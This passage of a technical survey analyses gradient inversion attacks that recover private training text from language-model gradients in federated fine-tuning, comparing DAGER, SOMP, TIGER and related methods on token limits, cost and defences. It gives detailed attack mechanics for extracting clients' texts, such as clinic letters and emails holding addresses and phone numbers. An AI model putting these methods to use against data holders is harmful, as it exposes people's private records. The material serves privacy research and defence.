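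The search takes far fewer checks for a decoder than for an encoder. Take eight sentences of 20 tokens, with eight candidates at each position. For a decoder, the attacker extends eight beginnings with eight tokens at each of 20 positions, for a total of 1,280 checks. If the whole batch shares a single list of up to 160 tokens, as for LLaMA, the total is about 26,000. For an encoder, there are $8^{20}$ possible sentences, or about $10^{18}$. Petrov and colleagues shorten the search by using the end-of-sentence markers to work out the sentence lengths, solving the shortest sentences first and removing their tokens from the lists. They also cap the search at 10 million combinations, which in this example would cover about one in 100 billion of the possible sentences.

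Gradient matching recovered far more text from BERT than from a GPT-2 of the same width. *DAGER* recovers more from GPT-2, which makes the decoders that most companies now fine-tune the more exposed models. Neither architecture is safer in itself, so LAMP's low score on GPT-2 was evidence of the attack's limits rather than the model's safety.

The attack also works on large models. For LLaMA-2 7B, the query gradients of the two layers hold about 34 million numbers, or 0.5% of the full update. The attacker runs each candidate through only one of the model's 32 layers and never runs the model backwards. Petrov and colleagues recovered batches of up to 128 sentences from this model almost word for word.

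### What the embedding table gives away

The gradient of the embedding table leaks in a simpler way. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a row only where its token occurs. The gradient of the row for token $v$ is therefore a sum over the places where $v$ stands in the batch:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^{\text{in}}_v} = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i = v} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_i}$$

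Here $s_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $e_i$ is its embedding vector. If $v$ does not occur, the sum is empty and the row is exactly zero. The non-zero rows therefore show which words are in the batch. Melis and colleagues used this in 2019 to identify people and places in training texts.

This leak has no token limit, so a batch of 10,000 tokens leaves as clear a word list as a batch of ten. It is also hard to remove by pruning, a defence that deletes small gradient entries and takes little compute. Gupta and colleagues deleted all but the largest 0.01% of the entries and still recovered 90% of the words with no false positives. Pruning harmed the model more than the attack, raising the model's perplexity on new text from 11.5 to 19.2.

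The list does not show how often each word occurred. If the model learns its position vectors, as GPT-2 does, the non-zero rows of the position table's gradient also reveal the length of the longest sentence in the batch.

Position vectors can give away much more. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, studied transformers for images. The model adds a learned position vector to each input vector, so for a single image, the gradient of the position table equals the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention layer's input, $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial Z$. Applying the linear-layer identity to the query, key and value matrices then gives

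$$Z^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Z} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^Q} (W^Q)^\top + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^K} (W^K)^\top + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W^V} (W^V)^\top$$

The attacker knows everything in this equation except $Z$ and can solve for it directly. This works only if the position vectors feed into the attention layer without normalisation in between, a condition that real models often do not meet. Lu and colleagues advise clients to use fixed position vectors or to withhold the gradient of those vectors.

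### Tied embeddings

The clean list of words depends on how the model produces its output. In its last step, a language model compares its final vector with a table containing one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a probability. Untied models, such as the Pythia family, keep this output table separate from the input table, while tied models, including GPT-2, Gemma and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, use the input table for both purposes.

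Shrikanth and colleagues show what tying does to the gradient. Let $h_x$ be the model's final vector after reading a beginning $x$, and let $p(v \mid x)$ be the probability it gives to $v$ as the next token. Up to a weighting for each position, the output side adds to row $v$ the amount

$$\sum_x \big(p(v \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[v \text{ follows } x]\big)\, h_x$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if $v$ really came next and 0 otherwise. The model gives every token some probability, however small, so almost every row of the gradient is non-zero and the simple test fails. The attacker has to estimate which rows also carry a contribution from the input side.

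Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives from Pythia-160M, which doesn't tie its input and output embedding tables. From GPT-2, which does, they recovered 875 of 906, but only about one in five of the tokens they identified was correct, because they kept the 4,096 rows with the largest gradients. They add that small models meant to run on phones and laptops, which clients are most likely to train themselves, usually tie their tables.

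Gupta and colleagues reported recovering a perfect word list from GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of tying unless their gradient kept the input table's contribution separate. Tying also matters only when the loss is computed over the vocabulary. If a clinic fine-tunes GPT-2 to sort its letters into two classes, a small new output layer replaces the comparison with the vocabulary, and the input table's gradient reveals the words as clearly as in an untied model.

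Freezing the embedding table stops FILM but has no effect on *DAGER*, because the span check needs the table's contents, which the server already has, but not its gradient.

### Where the two sides part

The linear-layer identity is a theorem, so the two sides can agree on it and still disagree about whether it matters in practice, mainly because of the number of tokens behind an update. Petrov and colleagues write that $b$ almost always stays below $d$ for practical language models. That holds for short sentences, but 16 letters of 512 tokens make 8,192 tokens, twice the width of LLaMA-2 7B. Repeated words help the attacker in LLaMA's first layer, but much less in the second, where the same word has a different vector in each context. *SOMP* describes *DAGER* as unstable once many inputs or long texts push the attention gradient towards full rank. This limit comes from the span check, so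 other attacks may or may not get past it.

Wang and Li expected larger models to resist inversion better, but Petrov and colleagues expect the risk to grow with model size. If the span check is the relevant attack, true tokens are easier to distinguish from others in a wider model, though each check also takes more computation.

A partial upload can omit the gradients that an attack needs. *DAGER* uses the first two attention layers, so a client that sends only later layers would defeat its basic form. With LoRA, the matrix that receives the token vectors has only $r$ columns, so the limit falls from $d$ to $r$, although Petrov and colleagues report near-exact recovery at a high rank. Adapters can leak text even when the embedding table is frozen. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on an adapter placed directly after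 the frozen table. The adapter's input consists of plain embedding vectors, so the attacker can test every word in the vocabulary against the adapter's gradient.

The number of tokens mixed into a gradient depends on who is attacking. Suppose ten clinics each train on 400 tokens per round. The server sees each clinic's gradient separately, and 400 tokens is well under the limit set by GPT-2's width of 768. A clinic sees only the average of the other nine gradients, which comes from 3,600 tokens. That is far over GPT-2's limit and just under LLaMA-2 7B's limit of 4,096. A malicious server can get around the limit by altering the model.

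The remaining disagreement is about training conditions. The span check looks for vectors that fit the gradient almost exactly, so anything that disturbs the fit could hinder it. Random noise on every entry gives the gradient full rank, even when the batch has few tokens. Dropout on the token vectors would have a similar effect, because the client would feed the layer vectors with random entries set to zero while the attacker tested the intact ones. Shrikanth and colleagues list the absence of dropout as an assumption behind a central step of their attack. Petrov and colleagues report that *DAGER* survives several local steps and 16-bit rounding, but they leave testing it against differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise, to future work.

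## Batch size against model width

The span check stops working once the token count $b$ reaches the model width $d$, so a client can defeat it by training on enough text at once. The number of texts affects the check only through their total token count, and the number of parameters matters only because bigger models tend to be wider.

### Counting tokens

LLaMA-2 7B has a width of 4,096. A batch of 128 short texts with 30 tokens each comes to

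$$128 \times 30 = 3{,}840$$

tokens, which leaves 256 to spare. A batch of 8 documents with 1,024 tokens each comes to 8,192 tokens, twice the limit. The span check therefore works on the batch of 128 and fails on the batch of 8, although a batch size of 128 sounds much safer.

A client with little memory may use gradient accumulation, processing its batch in small pieces and adding up the gradients before sending them. The tokens in all the pieces then count toward the total.

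The limits for four models show how loosely they follow the number of parameters:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Width | Texts of 30 tokens below the limit | Texts of 512 tokens below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.12 | 768 | 25 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 | 1,280 | 42 | 2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 6.7 | 4,096 | 136 | 7 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 70.6 | 8,192 | 273 | 15 |

From the top row to the bottom, the parameter count grows more than 500-fold but the token limit only about elevenfold, because parameters grow roughly with the number of layers times $d^2$, while the limit grows with $d$.

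This condition differs from the one in the counting theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which compares the size of the whole update with the number of unknown input coordinates. For the smallest GPT-2, the unknowns outnumber the parameters only above about 161,000 tokens, roughly 200 times the number at which the span check fails. The two conditions coincide if the attacker uses a single query gradient, because its $d^2$ entries are fewer than the $b \times d$ unknowns exactly when $b$ exceeds $d$. Zhang and colleagues treat the stronger reconstructions from wider models as support for their theorem, but no batch in those tests is close to meeting the theorem's condition.

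### Reconstruction from batches of up to 128 texts

Petrov and colleagues ran their attack on 100 batches per setting, with sentences from three collections. The CoLA sentences are the shortest. SST-2 sentences (phrases and sentences from film reviews) typically have 4 to 13 words, and Rotten Tomatoes reviews 10 to 27. At a batch size of 16, ROUGE-1 was 100 in every case below. For larger batches it was:

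| Model | Texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | CoLA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | SST-2 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | Rotten Tomatoes | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | Rotten Tomatoes | 100.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | CoLA | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | SST-2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Rotten Tomatoes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

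Dividing the model width by the batch size gives the average text length that fits. For the smallest GPT-2, that is 24 tokens per text at batch 32, 12 at batch 64 and 6 at batch 128. Rotten Tomatoes reviews usually have more than 12 tokens, and the attack collapses at batch 64. CoLA sentences are short enough for the attack to work at batch 64 but not at 128. GPT-2 Large has room for 20 tokens per review at batch 64. Some batches of reviews fit within that limit and others do not, and the score of 44.1 is in between. LLaMA-2 7B has room for 32 tokens per text even at batch 128, and the attack recovers almost all of the text.

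The attack also collapses at the same batch size when the training changes. On Rotten Tomatoes, it scored 96.4 at batch 32 and 0.8 at batch 64 against a GPT-2 that Petrov and colleagues had first fine-tuned for two epochs. With next-token prediction in place of classification, the scores were 99.6 and 2.3. Length alone isn't an obstacle. On a single legal text of 512 tokens, the attack on GPT-2 was perfect, while LAMP scored 10.1.

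Zhang and colleagues report the same ROUGE scores, to the decimal, alongside their own measurements of task accuracy. The scores therefore appear to come from the original runs and do not independently confirm those results.

Some scores above the limit are nonzero because Petrov and colleagues added a workaround. They cap the span at $d - 20$ dimensions and drop the directions in which the gradient is weakest. Without this cutoff, they scored any batch with a full-rank gradient as zero. The CoLA result at batch 128 then fell from 30.3 to 0, and the SST-2 result at batch 64 from 92.9 to 75.0, which suggests that about a quarter of those SST-2 batches had filled the space. The Rotten Tomatoes scores suggest a steeper drop above the limit than the gradual one they describe, since doubling the batch once took GPT-2 from nearly full recovery to almost none.

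### A failure far below the limit

Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2025, using SST-2 sentences. They measured only the first stage of the attack, by counting how many of the client's true tokens passed the span check in the first attention layer.

| Sentences in the batch | True tokens that passed | Cases in which no token passed (of 60) |
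|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.28% | 0 |
| 2 | 58.45% | 4 |
| 4 | 18.12% | 27 |
| 8 | 1.05% | 58 |

This model has a width of 2,048, and eight SST-2 sentences probably have fewer than 200 tokens in total, less than a tenth of that limit. Exceeding the limit would also cause a different failure. False tokens would pass the span check along with the true ones, so 100% of the true tokens should still pass. Here the true tokens failed, and in nearly every batch of eight, the rest of the vocabulary failed too.

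Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger batches leave less information about each text in the gradient. This is hard to reconcile with the results on GPT-2. *DAGER* recovered batches of eight SST-2 sentences from it with a ROUGE-1 of 100, even though GPT-2 is less than half as wide as Qwen3. If the effect were general, larger batches would be a very good defence, because Qwen3's accuracy on the task fell only from 94.15% at batch 1 to 93.98% at batch 8.

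The way the attacker computes the span may be one cause. Each perpendicular direction in the span has a singular value, which measures how strongly the gradient extends in that direction. Directions with tiny singular values are usually rounding error, so the attacker discards those below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the attacker also discards directions that carry information about the text.

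The earlier example in three dimensions shows the effect. The client's tokens were $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and the gradient's columns filled a plane. The two directions of that plane are $(1,1,2)$, with a singular value of $\sqrt{21} \approx 4.6$, and $(1,-1,0)$, with a singular value of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. Suppose the attacker sets the threshold at 3. Only the line along $(1,1,2)$ remains, and the nearest point on it to the true token $(1,0,1)$ is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. The distance is

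$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(-\tfrac12\right)^2} \approx 0.71$$

The other true token is just as far away, and the false token $(1,1,0)$ still fails. No candidate passes, although the gradient has not changed.

In a real model, losing a single direction could be enough to make the first-layer check fail, because most token vectors extend at least slightly in any given direction and the check tolerates a distance of only $10^{-5}$. The risk grows with batch size, because averaging the loss over more texts shrinks each text's share of the gradient. Petrov and colleagues lowered their threshold for singular values from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ as batches grew. Zhang and colleagues report neither their thresholds nor the number format of the gradients, so it is unclear whether they made the same adjustment.

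The number format could have the same effect. *TIGER*, a later related paper, tests *DAGER* on Google's Gemma-3-4B with four texts of 16 tokens. *DAGER* scored 90.6 on ROUGE-1 with gradients in the usual 32-bit format. It scored zero with gradients in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, because rounding pushed true tokens over the threshold. Alibaba distributes Qwen3's weights in BF16, so an experimenter could easily end up with gradients in that format. Petrov and colleagues, however, recovered 32 reviews almost perfectly from a 16-bit version of LLaMA-3.1 8B, perhaps because they used a different 16-bit format or rounded at a different step.

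Normalisation is a less likely cause of the failure. LLaMA and Qwen3 rescale each token vector before the attention layer, so an attacker must rescale the candidates in the same way. An attack that skipped this step should also have failed on single sentences, but there 92% of the true tokens passed. Qwen3 also normalises its queries and keys, but only after multiplying by the weight matrices, so the linear-layer identity still holds.

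The code is another possible cause. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), which proposes a defence against these attacks, lists the text-generating models that the public *DAGER* code supports: GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and the 8-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3 and LLaMA-3.1. A run on Qwen3 therefore needs adapted code, and settings that suit one model may not suit another. For Gemma, *TIGER*, which shares three authors with *DAGER*, had to loosen the second-layer threshold from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1}$ because stricter values removed true tokens. With that change, the attack scored 93.7 on one text of 16 tokens and 85.8 on eight. Even this milder decline happened far below the limit, since eight such texts have 128 tokens and Gemma-3-4B has a width of 2,560.

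No source explains the Qwen3 result. Rerunning the attack in 32-bit precision and comparing the number of directions kept with the number of tokens would show whether the attacker had discarded part of the text. Until then, a client has little reason to rely on the attack's failure, because an attacker might fix it by changing a threshold.

### Longer texts mixed together

*SOMP* provides another case in which the attack weakens early. Its tests of *DAGER* used IMDB film reviews, cut off at 512 tokens, on the smallest GPT-2 and on GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with the same width as LLaMA-2 7B. The ROUGE-1 scores were:

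| Reviews in the batch | Most tokens possible | GPT-2 (width 768) | GPT-J-6B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 87.2 | 93.2 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

On GPT-J-6B, the attack lost 11 points at four reviews, even though the batch could contain at most half as many tokens as the model's width. More surprisingly, it declined at almost the same rate on the much narrower GPT-2. Eight IMDB reviews usually have several times as many tokens as GPT-2's width of 768, so the attack should have failed almost completely, as it did on 64 short reviews in the original tests. *SOMP*'s results are hard to reconcile with those tests, and the paper uses its own reimplementation of the attack.

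The sample outputs suggest that the sentence-building stage was part of the problem. *DAGER* merged reviews with similar openings, repeated words that fitted locally and ended one review with a phrase from another. A full span would explain these errors on GPT-2, where false continuations pass the check, but not the poorer reconstruction on GPT-J-6B at two or four reviews. On GPT-J-6B, the number of texts seems to matter as well as the total number of tokens, perhaps because each additional text adds beginnings that the attacker can confuse.

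### The cost of attacking a wide model

If the texts fit under the limit, the remaining obstacle is computing time. Petrov and colleagues needed about six minutes to attack a batch of 32 Rotten Tomatoes reviews on GPT-2, and about 24 minutes on LLaMA-2 7B with a more powerful GPU. Attacking a batch of 128 reviews on LLaMA-2 7B took a little over five hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020.

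They also derive how the time grows. Let $P$ be the length of the longest text, $B$ the number of texts and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. For models like LLaMA, the time grows in proportion to

$$PBV d^2 + d^3 + P^4 B^3 d^2$$

The first term covers checking every word in the vocabulary, the middle term calculating the span, and the last term searching for sentences. The expression does not include the number of layers or the total number of parameters. Doubling the width multiplies the first and last terms by four and the middle term by eight.

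The attack time depends more on the texts than on the model. In the search term, doubling the number of texts multiplies the time by eight, and doubling their length multiplies it by sixteen. If all the texts are equally long, then $b = PB$ and $P^4B^3 = b^3P$, so the same number of tokens takes longer to recover from a few long texts than from many short ones. By this formula, eight texts of 500 tokens take 16 times as long to search as 128 texts of about 31 tokens. In practice the time can grow more slowly. Going from 64 to 128 reviews on LLaMA-2 7B made the attack take 4.7 times as long, whereas the search term alone would give a factor of eight.

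LLaMA-3.1 70B is twice as wide as LLaMA-2 7B, so the attack can handle twice as many tokens. A batch of short reviews that reaches this limit would multiply the search term by up to 32, increasing the time on one GPU from five hours to about a week. This is a rough extrapolation, since Petrov and colleagues attacked a model of this size only with a single text. The checks on different candidates are independent, so an attacker could divide the work among several GPUs, which a server operator who wants a hospital's letters could afford.

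Larger batches do protect text from this attack on encoders such as BERT, because the search becomes unmanageable long before the token limit matters. With a batch of eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the attack took almost two hours on BERT and reached a ROUGE-1 of 37.1. On GPT-2, which has the same width, it took about two minutes and reached 100.

### Test sentences and real documents

The best-known results, with batches of 64 or 128, come from sentences of 4 to 27 words. The only longer texts that Petrov and colleagues tried were judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which they attacked one at a time. A single document that filled GPT-2's 1,024-token input would already exceed the attack's limit of 768 tokens for that model.

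This mismatch is larger in newer models. LLaMA-3.1 8B accepts about 128,000 tokens, 125 times as many as GPT-2, but is only about five times as wide. Short texts such as chat messages and search queries still fit under the limit. Sixteen messages of 20 tokens total 320 tokens, which is under the limit for every model in the first table. Sixteen clinic letters of 512 tokens total 8,192 tokens, which is twice the limit for LLaMA-2 7B and equal to the limit for LLaMA-3.1 70B.

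Long documents don't protect a client that trains on only a few at a time. Four 512-token letters total 2,048 tokens, half the 4,096-token limit for LLaMA-2 7B, and a clinic with one modest GPU may not be able to process more than that per step. If the clinic sends a gradient after every step, each letter is vulnerable to the attack. If it instead accumulates gradients over five such steps before sending an update, the update covers 10,240 tokens, which exceeds the limit, and the span check fails.

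Petrov and colleagues recommend larger batches as one safeguard, along with secure aggregation and noise. But with short texts of 10 tokens per sentence, a client that fine-tunes LLaMA-2 7B would need more than 400 sentences behind every update to exceed the limit. A rule such as "use batches of at least 16" is therefore little help in judging safety unless it also gives the length of the texts. Comparing the number of tokens behind each update with $d$ is easy and shows whether the span check can work in principle. It does not show that the text is safe, since *SOMP* and other newer attacks combine the span with further information from the gradient.

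## Recovering text from batches above the token limit

Above the token limit, a query gradient no longer separates true tokens from false ones. But it is only a small part of a full update, and the rest also depends on the text. *SOMP* (March 2026) and Shrikanth and colleagues (November 2026) combine several parts of the gradient and recover text from batches well above the limit. *TIGER* (June 2026) stays below the limit but recovers text in cases where the plain check fails.

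### Choosing the sentences that explain the sum

A client's gradient is the average of the gradients of its individual texts. An attacker with a list of candidate sentences that includes the true ones could compute each candidate's gradient and look for the few whose average matches the client's. *SOMP* treats inversion as this selection problem. The token limit does not apply to the selection itself, because it compares whole matrices instead of testing single vectors. One query gradient of GPT-J-6B has 16.8 million entries, so thousands of candidates can have clearly different gradients even if the batch has more than 4,096 tokens. The main difficulty is building a candidate list that includes the true sentences.

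The attacker first scores individual tokens. Transformers divide attention among several heads, each with its own slice of the query matrix. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads with 64 columns each. For every token in the vocabulary, the attacker measures how far the token's query lies from the subspace given by each head's slice of the gradient, and how much that distance varies between heads. A third score comes from the gradient of the feed-forward step. Once a batch has more than 64 independent tokens, no single slice of GPT-2's gradient can show for certain whether a token was in the batch, so the attacker ranks the tokens and keeps the best, from 960 for a single text to 3,200 for a batch of 16.

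The attacker then builds sentences from these tokens with a beam search, which extends several partial sentences and keeps the highest-scoring few at each step. The score combines the distance from the second layer's gradient with the probability the shared model assigns to the next word. It therefore favors ordinary phrasing over unusual names and numbers, which a span check alone does not do.

The final selection uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method from signal processing. Suppose a gradient has only three entries and the client averaged the gradients of two sentences, $g_1 = (4,0,2)$ and $g_2 = (0,2,2)$. The server receives $(2,1,2)$. The attacker's list contains both sentences and a third that was not in the batch, with gradient $g_3 = (4,0,1)$.

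1. The attacker takes the inner product of each candidate with $(2,1,2)$ and divides it by the candidate's length. The results are 2.68 for $g_1$, 2.43 for $g_3$ and 2.12 for $g_2$, so the attacker picks $g_1$.
2. The multiple of $g_1$ that fits best is 0.6. Subtracting it leaves $(-0.4, 1, 0.8)$.
3. Against this remainder, $g_2$ scores 1.27 and $g_3$ only 0.19, so the attacker picks $g_2$.
4. The attacker refits both weights together and gets 0.5 for each. This reproduces $(2,1,2)$ exactly, and the search stops.

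The false sentence beat $g_2$ in the first round only because it resembled $g_1$. Removing this selection stage hurt *SOMP* more than removing any other component.

*SOMP* gives these ROUGE-2 scores for film reviews of up to 512 tokens:

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2, DAGER | GPT-2, SOMP | GPT-J-6B, DAGER | GPT-J-6B, SOMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 78.8 | 94.6 | 72.0 | 93.6 |
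| 4 | 71.6 | 86.3 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 68.5 | 39.2 | 73.5 |

The batches of eight are usually well above GPT-2's token limit. With 16 reviews on GPT-J-6B, *SOMP* scored 76.4 and *DAGER* 31.6, although it is unclear on which measure. The paper labels the scores ROUGE-L, but its ROUGE-L scores for four and eight reviews are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores above. It also claims meaningful recovery from batches of 128, but shows this only as a curve.

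The reconstructions are readable but flawed. For example, "doing yourself a favor" came back as "be yourself a favor favor a a a a". Quality depends on how much computation the attacker uses. With eight reviews, widening the beam from 2 partial sentences to 12 raised ROUGE-L from 37.1 to 79.3. Attacking 16 reviews on GPT-2 took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, depending on the beam width, compared with 19 minutes for *DAGER*.

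The span check's failure on Qwen3-1.7B with eight short sentences remains unexplained. On the larger Qwen3-8B, *SOMP* scored 88.2 on eight English reviews and between 72.8 (French) and 84.4 (Chinese) on 16 reviews in five languages, so nothing about this family of models seems to keep text out of the gradient.

### A span check without a threshold

*TIGER* does away with the fixed threshold that makes *DAGER* so sensitive to rounding. The attacker starts from a random vector, runs it through the first layers of the model, and adds up how far it lies from the subspace at each layer:

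$$\ell = \sum_{l=1}^{15} \mathcal{D}\!\left(\frac{\bar z^{\,l}}{\|\bar z^{\,l}\|},\, P^l\right)^2$$

Here $\bar z^{\,l}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, $P^l$ is the projection onto the span of that layer's query gradient, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between a vector and its projection. The attacker adjusts the starting vector to lower the sum. Dividing by the length keeps the attacker from doing this by simply shrinking the vector to zero. For each token, the attacker takes 3,000 steps from each of 500 random starts, keeps the best result, and picks the vocabulary token whose vector is closest to it in direction.

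The earlier three-dimensional example shows why one layer is not enough. The false token $(1,1,0)$ lay 1.155 away from the plane of the client's two tokens. An attacker who moves from there to the nearest point on the plane reaches $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, where the distance is zero. This point is an even mixture of the two true tokens and equally close to both, so it identifies neither. Deeper layers can rule out such mixtures because they transform the vector non-linearly, which usually moves a mixture out of the subspace. In the tests, reconstruction improved quickly over the first few layers and levelled off at 10 to 15 layers.

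With decoders, the attacker recovers each text one token at a time. Every text's opening token is an equally good solution, so the search tends to find the same one repeatedly. A penalty on directions used by earlier openings prevents this. With encoders, the attacker has to optimise the whole batch at once. An extra term keeps several texts from collapsing into copies of one by making the recovered vectors cover the entire subspace. Without this term, ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2 to 41.4 on four texts of 32 tokens.

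On Gemma-3-4B, a decoder, *TIGER* scored about 99 on ROUGE-1 for up to four texts of 16 tokens and 92.2 for eight, a few points above *DAGER*. Its main advantage there is that it still works after rounding and with some noise. When Kalikman et al. added slight noise and kept the total at 128 tokens, *TIGER* scored 91.2 on a single text and 39.7 on eight, so for this attack a few long texts are easier to recover than many short ones.

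The gain is larger on encoders, where *DAGER*'s search had become unmanageable. Even two texts of 16 tokens allow about $10^{35}$ arrangements if the attacker knows only which tokens occur. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder that Google built for search, *TIGER* reached a ROUGE-1 of 60.3 on 16 texts of 16 tokens, against 23.3 for LAMP. Larger batches therefore protect encoders less than the tests on BERT suggested. Word order remains difficult to recover, with a ROUGE-1 of 64.5 but a ROUGE-L of only 26.5 on single texts of 256 tokens.

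None of these batches came near the token limit. The largest had 256 tokens, a third of EmbeddingGemma's width. The attacker also had to know the number and length of the texts. *TIGER* reports that its signal weakens or disappears as the token count approaches the width.

### Verify, subtract, repeat

In the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, the attacker is another client who sees only the average of everyone else's gradients. Their method repeats four steps until it finds no new sentences.

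**Listing the words.** The attacker reads the word list off the embedding table's gradient, as in FILM, and then works out a second quantity for each token, using a feature of Pythia and GPT-J. In GPT-2 and LLaMA, the feed-forward step processes the output of the attention step, so its input depends on the preceding words. In Pythia and GPT-J, both steps process the same input side by side, a design known as parallel-residual. In the first layer, the feed-forward input therefore depends only on the token itself, and the attacker can compute it. The gradient of this step's output matrix is

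$$G = \sum_{\text{tok}} d_{\text{tok}}\, a_{\text{tok}}^\top$$

where $a_{\text{tok}}$ is the known activation for a token and $d_{\text{tok}}$ is the unknown sum, over all places where the token occurs, of the loss gradient at the first layer's output. With $G$ and every $a_{\text{tok}}$ in hand, the attacker solves for every $d_{\text{tok}}$ by least squares.

This step lets the attack exceed the token limit. The solution is unique if the activations are linearly independent, which requires the number of distinct tokens to be at most the width of the feed-forward step. A token repeated in the batch counts only once. The width is four times $d$ in these models, or 3,072 for Pythia-160M.

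The attacker proposes sentences by running a separate beam search from each word on the list. To extend "the surgeon", the attacker computes the model's final vector after those words and compares it with each row of the output table's gradient. If "called" followed "the surgeon" in the batch, this vector is one of those summed in the row for "called", so the two should point in similar directions. Before the comparison, the attacker removes the components that all rows share. Words to which the model assigns a high probability also get a small bonus. In a test on 128 sentences, the full method recovered 100 exactly, compared with 48 without the bonus and none without the comparison.

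Most of the proposed sentences are not in the batch, so the attacker has to test each one. Suppose that the batch contains "the surgeon called the ward twice" and "the patient refused surgery", with one token per word. The attacker computes the gradient that the first sentence would produce at each of its words and compares it with the client data's gradient for the same word. If the sentence is real, the two should be proportional, with a factor that reflects the sentence's weight in the average. This factor should be the same for "surgeon", "called" and "ward", and should also fit the $d_{\text{tok}}$ of each word. "The" fails the test because its row mixes contributions from both sentences, and the last word has no input gradient to test. The attacker still accepts the sentence, because three matching words are enough if one of them is near the end.

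"The patient refused surgery" does not pass yet, because only "patient" and "refused" match.

The attacker subtracts the accepted sentence's gradient, multiplied by its scaling factor, from the average. The remainder in the row for "the" comes only from the other sentence. "The", "patient" and "refused" now all match, so the attacker accepts that sentence too.

In the test on 128 sentences, the first pass found 51 and seven further passes found 49 more. *SOMP* also subtracts the part of the gradient it has explained, but it keeps choosing sentences until it has as many as the batch contains, even if the remaining candidates are poor. Shrikanth and colleagues stop when no remaining candidate meets their criterion, so their output is shorter but more trustworthy.

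### How much it recovers

The figure of 80.2% exact recovery in the abstract is for batches with four times as many tokens as the model's width. Only one of the listed settings has that ratio, 1,024 texts of 16 tokens on GPT-J-6B, and 821 of 1,024 is indeed 80.2%. Results on Pythia-160M, which has a width of 768, show how recovery changes with scale:

| Texts behind the average | Tokens at most | Multiple of width | Recovered exactly |
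|---|---|---|---|
| 32 emails, 48 tokens each | 1,536 | 2 | 100% |
| 128 film review sentences, 16 tokens each | 2,048 | 2.7 | 78.1% |
| 512 film review sentences, 8 tokens each | 4,096 | 5.3 | 40.8–43.2% |
| 512 film review sentences, 16 tokens each | 8,192 | 10.7 | 8.2% |

The range in the third row comes from two ways of reaching 512 sentences. Recovery was 43.2% with many clients using small batches and 40.8% with four clients using large batches, so the way sentences are divided among clients makes little difference. Recovery approaches zero as the aggregate grows further.

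Even in the last row, the attack recovered 42 sentences word for word. With medical texts instead of film reviews, it recovered 76. From a gradient averaged over 128 Enron emails, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered a home address, phone numbers, a note about a doctor's appointment and remarks on a deal. Attacking 32 texts of eight tokens took about a minute or less on one A100, and 64 texts of 16 tokens took 11 to 19 minutes.

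Text length matters separately from the token count. With 32 emails, recovery was complete at every tested length from 16 to 48 tokens, then dropped sharply at 96. That batch has up to 3,072 tokens, four times the width, but at the same ratio 80% of sentences were recovered from GPT-J-6B. A longer text gives the beam search more chances to make an error, and one wrong token prevents exact recovery. The abstract's claim of 100% precision does not hold here either. Precision was 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96, so one in three accepted texts was wrong at 96 tokens. Clinic letters of 512 tokens are far outside the tested range.

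Shrikanth and colleagues give several reasons for the decline with scale. The batch can contain more distinct words than the width of the feed-forward step, and even when it doesn't, the words' activations may be too similar to separate. When a word is common, its many contexts are merged into one sum. Subtraction helps only after at least one sentence has passed, so the attack can fail at the start if every sentence in the batch shares most of its words with others.

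### Which models and updates it needs

The full attack works only on parallel-residual models such as Pythia and GPT-J, whereas LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen use the sequential design. A reduced version without the feed-forward evidence does much worse on sequential models. On GPT-2, across 12 combinations of dataset and batch size, it accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct, and found nothing in batches of 8,192 tokens. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 of 32 short sentences from a batch of at most 256 tokens, a sixteenth of the model's width. Petrov and colleagues recovered batches of that kind almost perfectly from LLaMA-2 7B, which has the same width and a similar design. There is therefore little evidence of exact recovery above the limit for most models that companies now fine-tune.

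The attack also relies on full fine-tuning, because it needs the gradients of the input table, the output table and the first feed-forward step. If a client freezes the embedding tables, the attacker gets neither the word list nor the clues to word order.

### Why the older attacks scored zero

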